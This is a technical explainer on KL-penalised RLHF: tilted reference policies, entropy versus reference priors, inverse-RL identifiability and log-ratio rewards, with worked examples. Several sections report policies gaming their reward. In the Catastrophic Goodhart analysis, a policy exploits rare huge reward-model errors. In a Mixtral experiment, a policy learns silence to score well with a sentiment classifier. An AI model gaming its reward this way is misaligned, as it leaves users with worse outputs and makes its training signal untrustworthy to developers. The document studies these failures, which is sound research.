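Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives a plain answer a probability of 0.60, a better answer 0.39 and gibberish 0.01. The reward model correctly scores the better answer above the plain one but overrates the gibberish, so r/β is 1 for the plain answer and 2 for each of the other two.

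| Response | Reference | r/β | Tilted reference | Policy from uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Better answer | 0.39 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

With a uniform prior, only the reward distinguishes the gibberish from the better answer, so they become equally likely when the reward model mistakenly gives them the same score. The tilted reference keeps the reference model's original odds of 39 to 1 in favor of the better answer.

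This protection depends on β. Suppose the reward model makes a slightly larger mistake and scores the gibberish at 2.5. With β = 1, the gibberish has a probability of only 3% under the tilted reference. With β = 0.1, its probability is 79%, because its half-point advantage in reward multiplies its odds relative to the better answer by e⁵, or about 148.

The optimal policy never leaves the reference's support, the set of responses to which the reference gives some probability, because the KL penalty for leaving it would be infinite. Language models normally give at least a tiny probability to every token, so in practice most bad responses incur a large KL penalty but remain possible.

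Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy. The paper presents this as a guarantee against collapse onto a few outputs, but the guarantee is weak, since a probability of one in a million satisfies it.

### The reference as a Bayesian prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, then rescales the result. The tilted reference has the same form, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that we should treat the tilted reference as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the optimum is the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on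 the text being inoffensive.

The same interpretation works for other rewards if we shift them so that the highest is zero, which does not change the policy. The factor exp(r/β) then lies between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as the probability that a judge accepts the response. In the worked example, the judge accepts the plain answer 37% of the time and always accepts the other two. If we draw responses from the reference and discard the rejected ones, we keep 62%, and the ones we keep follow the tilted reference exactly.

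For long responses, this filter would usually reject far too many of them, so developers train a new model to approximate the target. Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view partly because it separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. A bad result can come from a target that doesn't express what people want, or from training that fails to reach a good target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that the KL-penalised optimum equals the Bayesian posterior for any β, and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, the standard way to approximate a posterior by optimisation.

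The Bayesian view also explains why some prior is necessary even when the reward is perfect. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which training on reward alone made text less fluent or less varied. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when a user wants only the best translation, because it lets us measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often poor.

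This interpretation does not determine which β to use. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) is the tenth power of exp(r), as if ten independent judges had each accepted the response, although there is only one reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

Training may also stop well before the policy reaches the tilted reference. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a known reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, their policies earned noticeably less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, although longer training removed most of the difference.

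Stopping training early can also limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty yields more learned reward than early stopping when both reach the same divergence from the reference, but no more true reward. If this holds generally, much of the reference model's benefit comes from starting training there and not moving too far from it. A method without a KL penalty could keep that benefit.

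### When the reference is weak

A penalty that keeps the policy close to a poor reference model can prevent the policy from becoming good. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. With β = 0.1, the tilted reference multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but still succeeds only 2% of the time. Halving β raises the success rate to 99.8%, but also makes the policy follow the reward model's errors more closely. Even without a penalty, a training run of two million samples would contain only about two correct solutions to learn from.

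*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical analysis of models that learn to plan paths. Without a KL penalty, the variety of the model's outputs keeps falling during training. A penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems. The penalty helps generalisation if the base model is already capable, but can hold back learning if the base model is weak.

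The starting model can also affect how a policy earns its reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained two models to summarise Reddit posts, with 60,000 human labels each. The model that started from the pretrained GPT-2 copied whole sentences 71% of the time, compared with 6% for the one that started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries. Labellers preferred the copying model's summaries in 80% of cases, and the researchers found 26 of 30 accurate, compared with 11 of 30 for the other model. So more supervised fine-tuning does not always give a better starting point, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the starting point from that of the penalty.

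### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely if very large errors are not rare enough. The paper treats the learned reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and considers the distribution of the error when the reference model generates the responses. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly, as t grows, than every exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0.

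In that case, a policy can very occasionally produce a response with an enormous error and otherwise behave like the reference. The table shows how far the policy diverges from the reference when it raises the average learned reward by about 10 in this way. The probability of an error above t is t⁻³ under the heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ under the light tail.

| Size of error sought | How often the policy seeks it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
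|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% of responses | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% of responses | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can reach any learned reward with almost no KL divergence, because the divergence required falls towards zero as the policy exploits rarer and larger errors. True quality stays near the reference's level, because almost all responses are unchanged. With the light tail, the policy needs a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however rare the errors are.

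The formula for the tilted reference also fails here. A heavy upper tail in the reward makes the average of exp(r/β) under the reference infinite for every β, so Z(x) does not converge and no optimal policy exists. A pretrained prior therefore prevents the divergence caused by long responses but not the one caused by extreme rewards. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

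To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The rewards for 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. The evidence was less clear for Starling's scores of random token sequences.

They also searched directly for strings with high rewards. The highest-reward string they found was so unlikely under Llama that using it for 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so there could still be others that raise the average reward more for the same divergence. Developers can also avoid the problem by capping the reward, although a cap distorts tasks such as stock trading, where the true gains and losses are heavy-tailed.

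The theorem for heavy tails shows that harmful policies exist at low KL divergence, not that training will find them. According to the light-tailed result, overoptimization should not happen when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but it does happen in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

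### What a small KL budget allows

A limit on KL divergence may sound stricter than it is. If a type of response has probability p under the reference model, a policy that produces only that type, with the same relative probabilities as the reference, has a divergence of log(1/p). A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a policy to always produce a type of response that has a one-in-22,000 chance under the reference, and a limit of 20 nats allows the same for a one-in-485-million chance.

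This matters because a language model is only an imitation of the people whom developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can have a small KL divergence from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people. Suppose a person never takes some harmful action, but the imitator, unsure of this, gives the action a probability of 1%. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is just 0.01. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes takes the harmful action and the person never does.

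Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised imitator that predicts from every computable explanation of the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. In a situation without precedent, it gives some probability to people switching to a new behaviour, especially a simple one. "Maximise the reward after this event" is a simple rule, so a policy can follow it while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a bound. That bound depends mainly on the length of the rule's description and does not grow with the number of later actions. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

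One experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model, as both the reference model and the environment. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was higher when a classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for a conversation of up to 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave these empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher also shifted toward silence, but less reliably.

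GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%. Most of the divergence came at the beginning. After a few silent turns, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy resembles its reference.

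The experiment shows a policy using up its budget on silence, a simple habit that human teachers rarely have. Silence is a mild failure, and the experiment does not confirm the theorem's claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the person, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference efficiently.

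### Matching people's preferences

Even a good reference can pull a policy away from what people prefer. The KL penalty has two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y|x)].

The entropy H(π) rewards variety, while the other term rewards responses that are likely under the reference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) argues for keeping only the entropy when a question has no single correct answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, but the reference recommends coffee only 10% of the time. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.1 for coffee and 0.4 × 0.9 for tea, so the tilted reference recommends coffee only 14% of the time. If the reference never recommended coffee, the tilted reference would never recommend it either, whatever the preference data.

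Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a regulariser R(π) that makes the policy proportional to exp(r), so that its odds between any two responses match the Bradley-Terry odds. At the optimum, the derivative of π·(r + R(π)), which is r + (πR)′, must be the same for all responses. A policy proportional to exp(r) has r = log π plus a constant, so (πR)′ must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives R = −log π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The expected value of −log π is the entropy, so preference matching is maximum entropy reinforcement learning with an entropy weight of exactly 1 and a uniform prior over responses.

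With this uniform prior, a small model, OPT-1.3B, failed to produce readable text. Perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The difference was much smaller on Llama-2-7B, where perplexity was 7.15 with the uniform prior and 5.48 with ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the uniform prior fails because there are a huge number of meaningless responses, which the reward model may not have learned to score low enough. The smaller difference on Llama does not show that its optimum is any better, since training starts from a fluent model and may stop far from the optimum.

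Xiao and colleagues' solution brings back the reference model, using the entropy bonus for responses whose probability under the reference is above a threshold and the usual KL penalty for the rest. They measured how far each policy's preferences between two responses were from the reward model's. On Llama with β = 1, this distance fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 with the new method, while perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. On OPT, the distance fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

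The average response on Llama also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The previous section's analysis predicts longer responses, because an entropy bonus rewards extra tokens. However, the reported entropy of the policy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the results do not show that its answers became more varied. The distance measure also comes directly from the method's objective and involves no new human judgements.

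Like the uniform prior, preference matching gives results that depend on how the options are listed. Suppose the possible responses are five recommendations of coffee and ten of tea, and 60% of people prefer any coffee response to any tea response. Each coffee response then gets a weight of 0.6 and each tea response a weight of 0.4, so the totals are 5 × 0.6 = 3 for coffee and 10 × 0.4 = 4 for tea. The policy matches people's preferences between any two responses but recommends tea 57% of the time.

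### Separate weights on entropy and the reference

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep both parts of the penalty but give them different weights. Their objective is

E[r(x,y)] + α·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y|x)].

Setting the derivative to zero for each response, as in the derivation for routes, gives α log π = r + β log π_ref plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

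π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α)·exp(r(x,y)/α).

When β = α, this is the usual tilted reference. When β = 0, the reference's probabilities are raised to the power 0, so they all become 1 and the prior is uniform over responses. For β between 0 and α, the exponent β/α flattens the reference. The table below applies the formula to the three responses from the worked example, which have rewards of 1, 2 and 2.

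| α | β | Plain answer | Better answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Doubling the entropy weight raises the probability of the plain answer, but it also makes the gibberish about five times as likely. A higher entropy weight makes previously unlikely responses more likely, regardless of their quality.

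Slocum and colleagues are mainly concerned about the small β that developers commonly use, between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another, and the reference gives the two equal probabilities. The reward model learns odds of 4 to 1, and with β = 0.1 the tilted reference raises these odds to the tenth power, which gives the majority's choice a probability of 99.9999%. Setting α = 1 restores the 80 to 20 split, and a small β can still discourage gibberish.

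They attribute this loss of variety to the KL penalty, but a uniform prior with α = 0.1 would give the same result in the example, so the reference isn't the cause. Xiao and colleagues describe a different problem, which remains at β = 1 and arises because the reference gives some responses higher probability than others. Removing the reference would solve that problem but wouldn't restore the lost variety.

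Slocum and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with a variant of DPO that has the optimum above. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the ordinary DPO model often reused the same name and family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature, a common remedy, flattens each token's distribution separately, and at a temperature of 1.4 the stories contained many non-words. The variant with α = 2β produced similarly varied stories with far fewer errors. It flattens the distribution over whole responses, so the most likely response remains the most likely. Across nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure, the variant always gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature, and in six it also beat more careful sampling methods.

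Varied answers can help a model solve hard problems when it has many attempts. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a test set of school mathematics problems, α = 1.2β gave 10% higher accuracy than ordinary DPO with 128 attempts per problem, and matched DPO's result with only 84. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On multiple-choice questions, the models with more entropy were less overconfident than the DPO model and about as accurate.

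The best results came from values of α between β and 1. Quality declined as α approached 1, the value that should represent preferences in proportion to how many people hold them. Slocum and colleagues suggest label noise as one explanation. If four out of five labellers choose the same answer and the fifth chooses another by mistake, a policy should nearly always give the majority's answer, and a small β usefully acts as a majority vote. But if the fifth labeller has a different opinion, the same β suppresses a minority view. Comparison datasets do not usually record whether a labeller made a mistake or disagreed, so a single setting for all prompts will be wrong for some of them.

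A policy can end up less varied than its target. The derivation showed that training minimises KL(π‖π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. Suppose the target gives two solutions a probability of 1/2 each. A policy that always produces the first has a divergence of only log 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas KL(π*‖π) would be infinite because the policy never produces the second. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this direction of the divergence makes common methods for training on problems with checkable answers prone to settle on one solution. Minimising the other direction would avoid this but requires samples from the target, which are hard to obtain. Changing α makes the target more varied but doesn't change the direction of the divergence, so a policy that has stopped producing one of the solutions may still not recover it.

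## Rewriting the reference model as part of the reward

Any policy that is optimal under RLHF's KL penalty is also optimal under an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform prior, if we add β times the reference model's log-probability to the reward. The two frameworks can therefore express the same policies, but they differ in how much information the learned reward has to contain.

### Moving the reference into the reward

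For any policy π, writing out the KL divergence gives

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = E[r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x)] + β·H(π).

The left side is the RLHF objective. The right side is a maximum entropy objective with entropy weight β and the reward

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x).

The two sides are equal for every policy, so they have the same optimum, and any other policy falls below it by the same amount on both sides. Hu and colleagues describe the optimum this way, treating the prior's log-probability and the weighted reward as two parts of a single energy function.

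The table applies the formula to the three responses from the previous section, with β = 1.

| Response | r | log π_ref | r′ | Policy from uniform prior and r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Better answer | 2 | −0.94 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Gibberish | 2 | −4.61 | −2.61 | 0.02 |

These are the probabilities of the tilted reference. The reward model still overrates the gibberish, but the extra term takes 4.61 off its score.

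Conversely, an entropy bonus with reward r′ is equivalent to a KL penalty with reward r′ − β log π_ref, as long as the reference gives every response nonzero probability. If the reference gives a response zero probability, r′ is minus infinity for that response, and no finite reward can replace the reference.

At the token level, we add β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward of each token a. The token's soft Q-value changes by the same amount, and the value V(s) stays the same because the factor π_ref(a|s) has only moved inside the exponential.

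The two objectives still differ in practice because the new reward r′ contains β, so it is correct for only one value of β. If a developer computes r′ with β = 1 and later halves the entropy weight, the optimum becomes proportional to π_ref²·exp(2r), which counts the reference twice. In the example, the gibberish would then have a probability of 0.05%, compared with 2% if the developer halved β in the original objective. Keeping the reference separate lets developers change the weight of the reward without changing the prior.

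### How large the extra reward is

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. Suppose 10³⁰ of them are acceptable answers to a question, equivalent to about 32 suitable choices for each token. The unacceptable strings then outnumber the acceptable ones by about 10⁶⁴ to 1.

If every acceptable string has one reward and every other string has a lower one, a uniform prior gives the two groups equal total probability when

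exp(gap/β) = 10⁶⁴, so gap = β·log(10⁶⁴) ≈ 147β.

The policy then still produces an unacceptable answer half the time. Reducing this to 1% takes another 4.6β of reward. All the strings have the same length, so a uniform prior over responses and a uniform prior over tokens give the same result here.

A reference model can provide this gap in reward. If it puts 99% of its probability on acceptable strings and spreads probability evenly within each group, β log π_ref is 152β higher for an acceptable string than for an unacceptable one. The learned reward then only has to distinguish between acceptable answers.

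The gap of 147β is 7.4β per token, so a 200-token answer with the same number of choices at each step would need about 1,470β. Such linear growth is realistic for human writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the log-loss of language models on each successive token of articles, stories and code, and found that it was mostly constant or fell slightly. Roughly speaking, then, each additional token multiplies the number of plausible texts by a similar factor.

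Lowering β shrinks the required gap. With β = 0.01 it is only about 1.5, which a reward model could easily produce. Accuracy is the harder problem. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one unacceptable string in 10⁶⁰ the same reward as an acceptable answer. There are 10³⁴ such strings, so under a uniform prior they are together 10,000 times as likely as all the acceptable answers, for any β. Under the reference model described above, their total probability before any reweighting is 10⁻⁶².

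Comparisons are a poor way to learn rewards this accurate. The two responses in a pair usually come from language models, so the data contain almost no random strings. Adding some would help only to a limited extent, because the Bradley-Terry loss is nearly flat when the reward difference is large. A difference of 10 already predicts the right choice with probability 0.99995, so further training would barely increase it.

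These numbers are for the optimal policy. A policy that starts as a fluent language model may never sample any of the 10³⁴ overrated strings during training. If so, its starting point protects it from errors that the uniform prior would not prevent.

### Habits that look like preferences

The identity also affects what we infer from behaviour. Suppose demonstrators follow a policy proportional to π₀·exp(r/β), where π₀ describes their habits. An analyst who assumes a uniform prior can fit the data perfectly with the reward r + β log π₀, so the habits appear to be part of what the demonstrators want.

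For example, a driver can cross a river by tunnel or by bridge. The bridge is worth 1 unit more to the driver, but out of habit the driver would take the tunnel 90% of the time if the two were equally good. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 for the tunnel and 0.1 × e = 0.27 for the bridge, so the driver takes the tunnel 77% of the time. An analyst who assumes a uniform prior infers that the bridge is worth log(0.23/0.77) = −1.2 relative to the tunnel, which is the sum of the true difference of 1 and the habit's contribution of log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2.

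The inferred reward predicts the driver's ordinary trips correctly, so more recordings of these trips would not reveal the mistake. The mistake matters when we use the reward for another purpose. A navigation system that maximises the reward will always choose the tunnel. If we instead combine the reward with a reference model that has learned the same habit, the habit counts twice and the policy takes the tunnel 97% of the time.

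An analyst who knows the reference policy π₀ can subtract β log π₀ from the inferred reward. This relies on the entropy term, which keeps the probability of every action above zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that entropy regularisation determines the reward up to potential shaping, and that other regularisers generally do not. Some of these produce policies that never take certain actions, and we can then infer only that the rewards for those actions are not too high.

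When the habit is unknown, we need to see the driver choose at different stakes to separate habit from reward. If the stakes double and the habit stays the same, the driver's log-odds for the bridge rise from −1.2 to −0.2, which means taking it 45% of the time. The increase of 1 is the true difference in reward at the original stakes, and the remaining −2.2 of the original log-odds is habit. Without such variation, any split between reward and habit fits the data equally well.

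In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a learner that wrongly assumes maximum causal entropy is still guaranteed to rank all policies correctly if and only if its only mistake is the entropy weight. This guarantee does not cover a learner that ignores a habit. Even a mild habit, which favours one option by odds of 60 to 40, makes the learner reverse any preference for the other option that is weaker than log 1.5, or about 0.4.

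The same paper has a more encouraging result for learners that only need to find the best policy. If the learner assumes that action probabilities are proportional to exponentiated ordinary Q-values, it finds the optimal policies whenever the demonstrators take the best action in each state more often than any other. Many real habits are weak enough to satisfy this condition, although the driver's is not.

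In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that two rewards can have a distance close to 1 and still produce nearly identical behaviour. Weak preferences are the simplest case. With no habit and β = 1, a driver who values the bridge at 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time and one who values it at −0.01 takes it 49.75% of the time, so a very small habit is enough to make one look like the other.

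They also show that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions change the state, can cause large errors. Those two results matter less for text, because training usually involves no discounting and appending a token has a known effect. All of these results are worst-case theorems, so they rule out a general guarantee but do not establish how large the error is for a typical set of demonstrations.

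### A language model's logits as soft Q-values

A language model gives every next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A maximum entropy policy turns soft Q-values into action probabilities in the same way. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that a language model's logits are soft Q-values, and that any model trained to predict the next token therefore already contains a reward function.

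Their argument starts from a form of inverse reinforcement learning that searches directly for Q-values. With an entropy weight of 1, it maximises the sum of

Q(s,a) − log Σ exp(Q(s,a′))

over the demonstrated tokens, where the sum inside the logarithm covers every possible token a′. This expression is the log-probability of token a under a policy proportional to exp(Q). Next-token training maximises the same log-probability, so the logits it produces also solve the inverse problem. The soft Bellman equations then give the reward of each token,

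r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave log π(y|x) + V(x). V(x) depends only on the prompt, so the hidden reward of a response is its log-probability plus a constant for that prompt.

When r = 0, the identity from the start of the section leaves the untuned pretrained model unchanged, and moving that model into the reward gives log π_ref. We could write any distribution that gives every string some probability in this way, including a model of random typing, so the identity does not show that likely text is good text.

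That conclusion needs a further assumption about the writers. Li and colleagues assume that the training data come from an expert who is optimal for the true reward plus an entropy bonus. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists near-optimal demonstrations as a condition. The assumption is plausible for carefully written example answers but much less so for web text, where a popular misconception can be more common than its correction. Li and colleagues warn that training a model on its own reward could amplify such biases.

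Another problem is that an answer's probability can be split among many wordings. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, divided equally among 1,000 wordings, and a wrong answer 20%, all on one wording. The wrong string is then 250 times as likely as any correct one, so its reward is 5.5 units higher, even though the model usually answers correctly.

The logits are also not the only solution. Adding 100 to every logit in one state leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training data cannot determine the overall level of the logits in each state. Such shifts amount to potential shaping, which does not affect comparisons between whole responses but can change the reward of individual tokens by any amount. The two training problems do have the same set of solutions, and *LC-ERD* (2026) argues from this that the logits must be the soft Q-values. But the set contains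 infinitely many functions, so the argument does not single out the logits.

On RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs with known better answers, the log-probability reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was higher for the better response in 70.2% of cases. The best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%, and the best way of prompting the same language model to act as a judge reached 64.6%. The log-probability reward was most accurate on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), and much less accurate on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). Because the model had already been instruction-tuned, these results do not measure how good a reward pretraining alone provides.

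Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on its own reward. Its average score on five tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. If the reward is log π and a KL penalty of strength β keeps the policy near the same model π, the optimal policy is proportional to π^(1+1/β). With β = 0.01, the coefficient in the experiment, the exponent is 101, and the optimal policy almost always gives the single most likely response. The improvement may therefore come from concentrating on answers that were already likely under the original model. In the paper's example, the original model's response turns into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution.

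The paper's theoretical guarantee for this training compares upper bounds on the loss of reward relative to the expert. The bound grows with the square of the response length for the original model, but only linearly for the trained one. A smaller upper bound is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the trained model is better.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derive the same equivalence for supervised fine-tuning in *Beyond Imitation*, then test whether the log-probability is a useful reward by itself. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations and continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. In one version, the reward for each token was its log-probability under the fine-tuned model. In the other, they subtracted the token's log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning, which makes the reward a log-ratio. They used GPT-4o to compare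 the responses after reinforcement learning with those of the fine-tuned models.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval win rate, log-ratio | AlpacaEval win rate, log-probability | Arena-Hard win rate, log-ratio | Arena-Hard win rate, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 49.8% | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 46.6% | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0% | 44.5% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
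| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 50.6% | 58.9% | 48.1% |

A win rate of 50% means no change. Training on the bare log-probability therefore gave no clear benefit and often made the model worse. The paper's explanation is that a log-probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the total and short responses score best. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability largely cancels this effect.

### The log-ratio reward

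Rearranging the formula for the tilted reference gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the log-ratio reward, β log(π/π_ref), contains everything that comparisons can determine. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) shows that the same step gives β log π(y|x) plus a constant when the objective has an entropy bonus and no reference. After training without a reference, we can still divide the trained model's probabilities by those of the starting checkpoint, but the loss did not train this ratio to match preferences.

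Ranking responses by the log-ratio can give very different results from ranking them by the model's own probability. Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO, which fits the log-ratio reward directly to comparisons, and checked how often each method ranked the better of two held-out responses first. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio was right 71.8% of the time and the model's own probability only 49.5%. If the starting model gives the worse response 100 times the probability of the better one, and training reduces this to 14 times, the log-ratio ranks the pair correctly even though the trained model still gives the worse response a higher probability. With β = 0.005, which allows larger changes, the log-ratio was right 76.6% of the time and the model's own probability 70.4%.

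### Changing β at decoding time

Training a new model for every candidate value of β is expensive. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by combining the reference with a single trained policy. Since exp(r/β) is proportional to π/π_ref, dividing β by a number λ gives the optimum

π_ref(y|x)·(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ, divided by its sum over responses.

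Setting λ = 0 gives the reference, λ = 1 gives the trained policy, and λ = 2 gives the policy that would be optimal with half the β. In the three-response example, raising λ from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from 0.36, 0.63 and 0.02 to 0.17, 0.81 and 0.02, exactly as halving β would.

For long responses, the sum is far too large to compute, so the method combines the two models' logits one token at a time, which is only an approximation. In the previous section's example, responses beginning with "No" always earned 1, while those beginning with "Yes" earned 0 or 2. The optimal policy began with "Yes" 61% of the time when β = 1. Halving β raises this to 79%, but combining the probabilities of the first token with λ = 2 gives only 70%. The token-level figure is lower because it doesn't account for how a smaller β also improves the choice of what follows "Yes".

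Applying the formula to a policy trained without a reference can give badly wrong results. With a uniform prior, the three responses have optimal probabilities of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. The gibberish is 42 times as likely as under the starting model. Setting λ = 2 squares this factor, which raises the probability of gibberish to 97%. For an entropy bonus, halving β correctly means squaring the policy's own probabilities, which gives the gibberish 47%. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, so the effect should be milder, but we still can't use the formula to work out what a different β would have produced.

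### Transferring a small model's tuning to a large one

The log-ratio reward of one model can also steer another. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues tune a small model and apply the change to a large pretrained one:

π(a|s) ∝ π_large(a|s)·π_small tuned(a|s)/π_small(a|s).

At each token, this is a tilted reference, with the large model as the prior and the log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned small model as the reward. Suppose tuning changes the small model's odds of beginning with a direct answer from 1:4 to 4:1. The same factor of 16 moves a large model's odds from 1:2 to 8:1. The large model needs no training, but generating each token requires running all three models.

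Dividing by the untuned small model's probabilities removes most of what the small model learned before tuning. Suppose the small model gives a correct date odds of 3 to 2 over a wrong one, both before and after tuning. The ratio of those odds is 1, so the large model keeps its own odds of, say, 4 to 1. Mitchell and colleagues used such combinations to separate the effects of scale in pretraining and tuning. They found that a larger pretrained model mainly improved factual accuracy, while tuning at a larger scale mainly improved helpfulness.

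Now suppose the small model was tuned to the optimum with an entropy bonus and no reference. If the reward model scored the two dates equally, the tuned model would give them equal probability. The ratio would then multiply the correct date's odds by 2/3, lowering the large model's odds from 4:1 to 2.7:1. Along with the learned reward, the ratio would transfer the small model's loss of knowledge. A policy that has stayed close to its starting checkpoint will have lost less, so the transfer may still work, but we would have to test it.

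### Scoring individual tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its log-ratio. If the policy is the tilted reference and the only reward comes at the end, the score of each token is

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text after adding the token. The score measures how much the token improves the value of the text. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the prompt has a value of 1.24. "Yes" raises the value to 1.43 and scores 0.19, while "No" lowers it to 1 and scores −0.24. If a response beginning with "Yes" goes on to earn 2, its remaining tokens score 0.57 in total, and if it earns 0, they score −1.43.

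These scores do not change when we add a constant to all the logits in a state, which solves one problem with reading the logits as Q-values. They still don't determine a unique reward for each token. Potential shaping can move reward between tokens without changing the total for the response, and the log-ratio is only one of the possible ways to divide that total.

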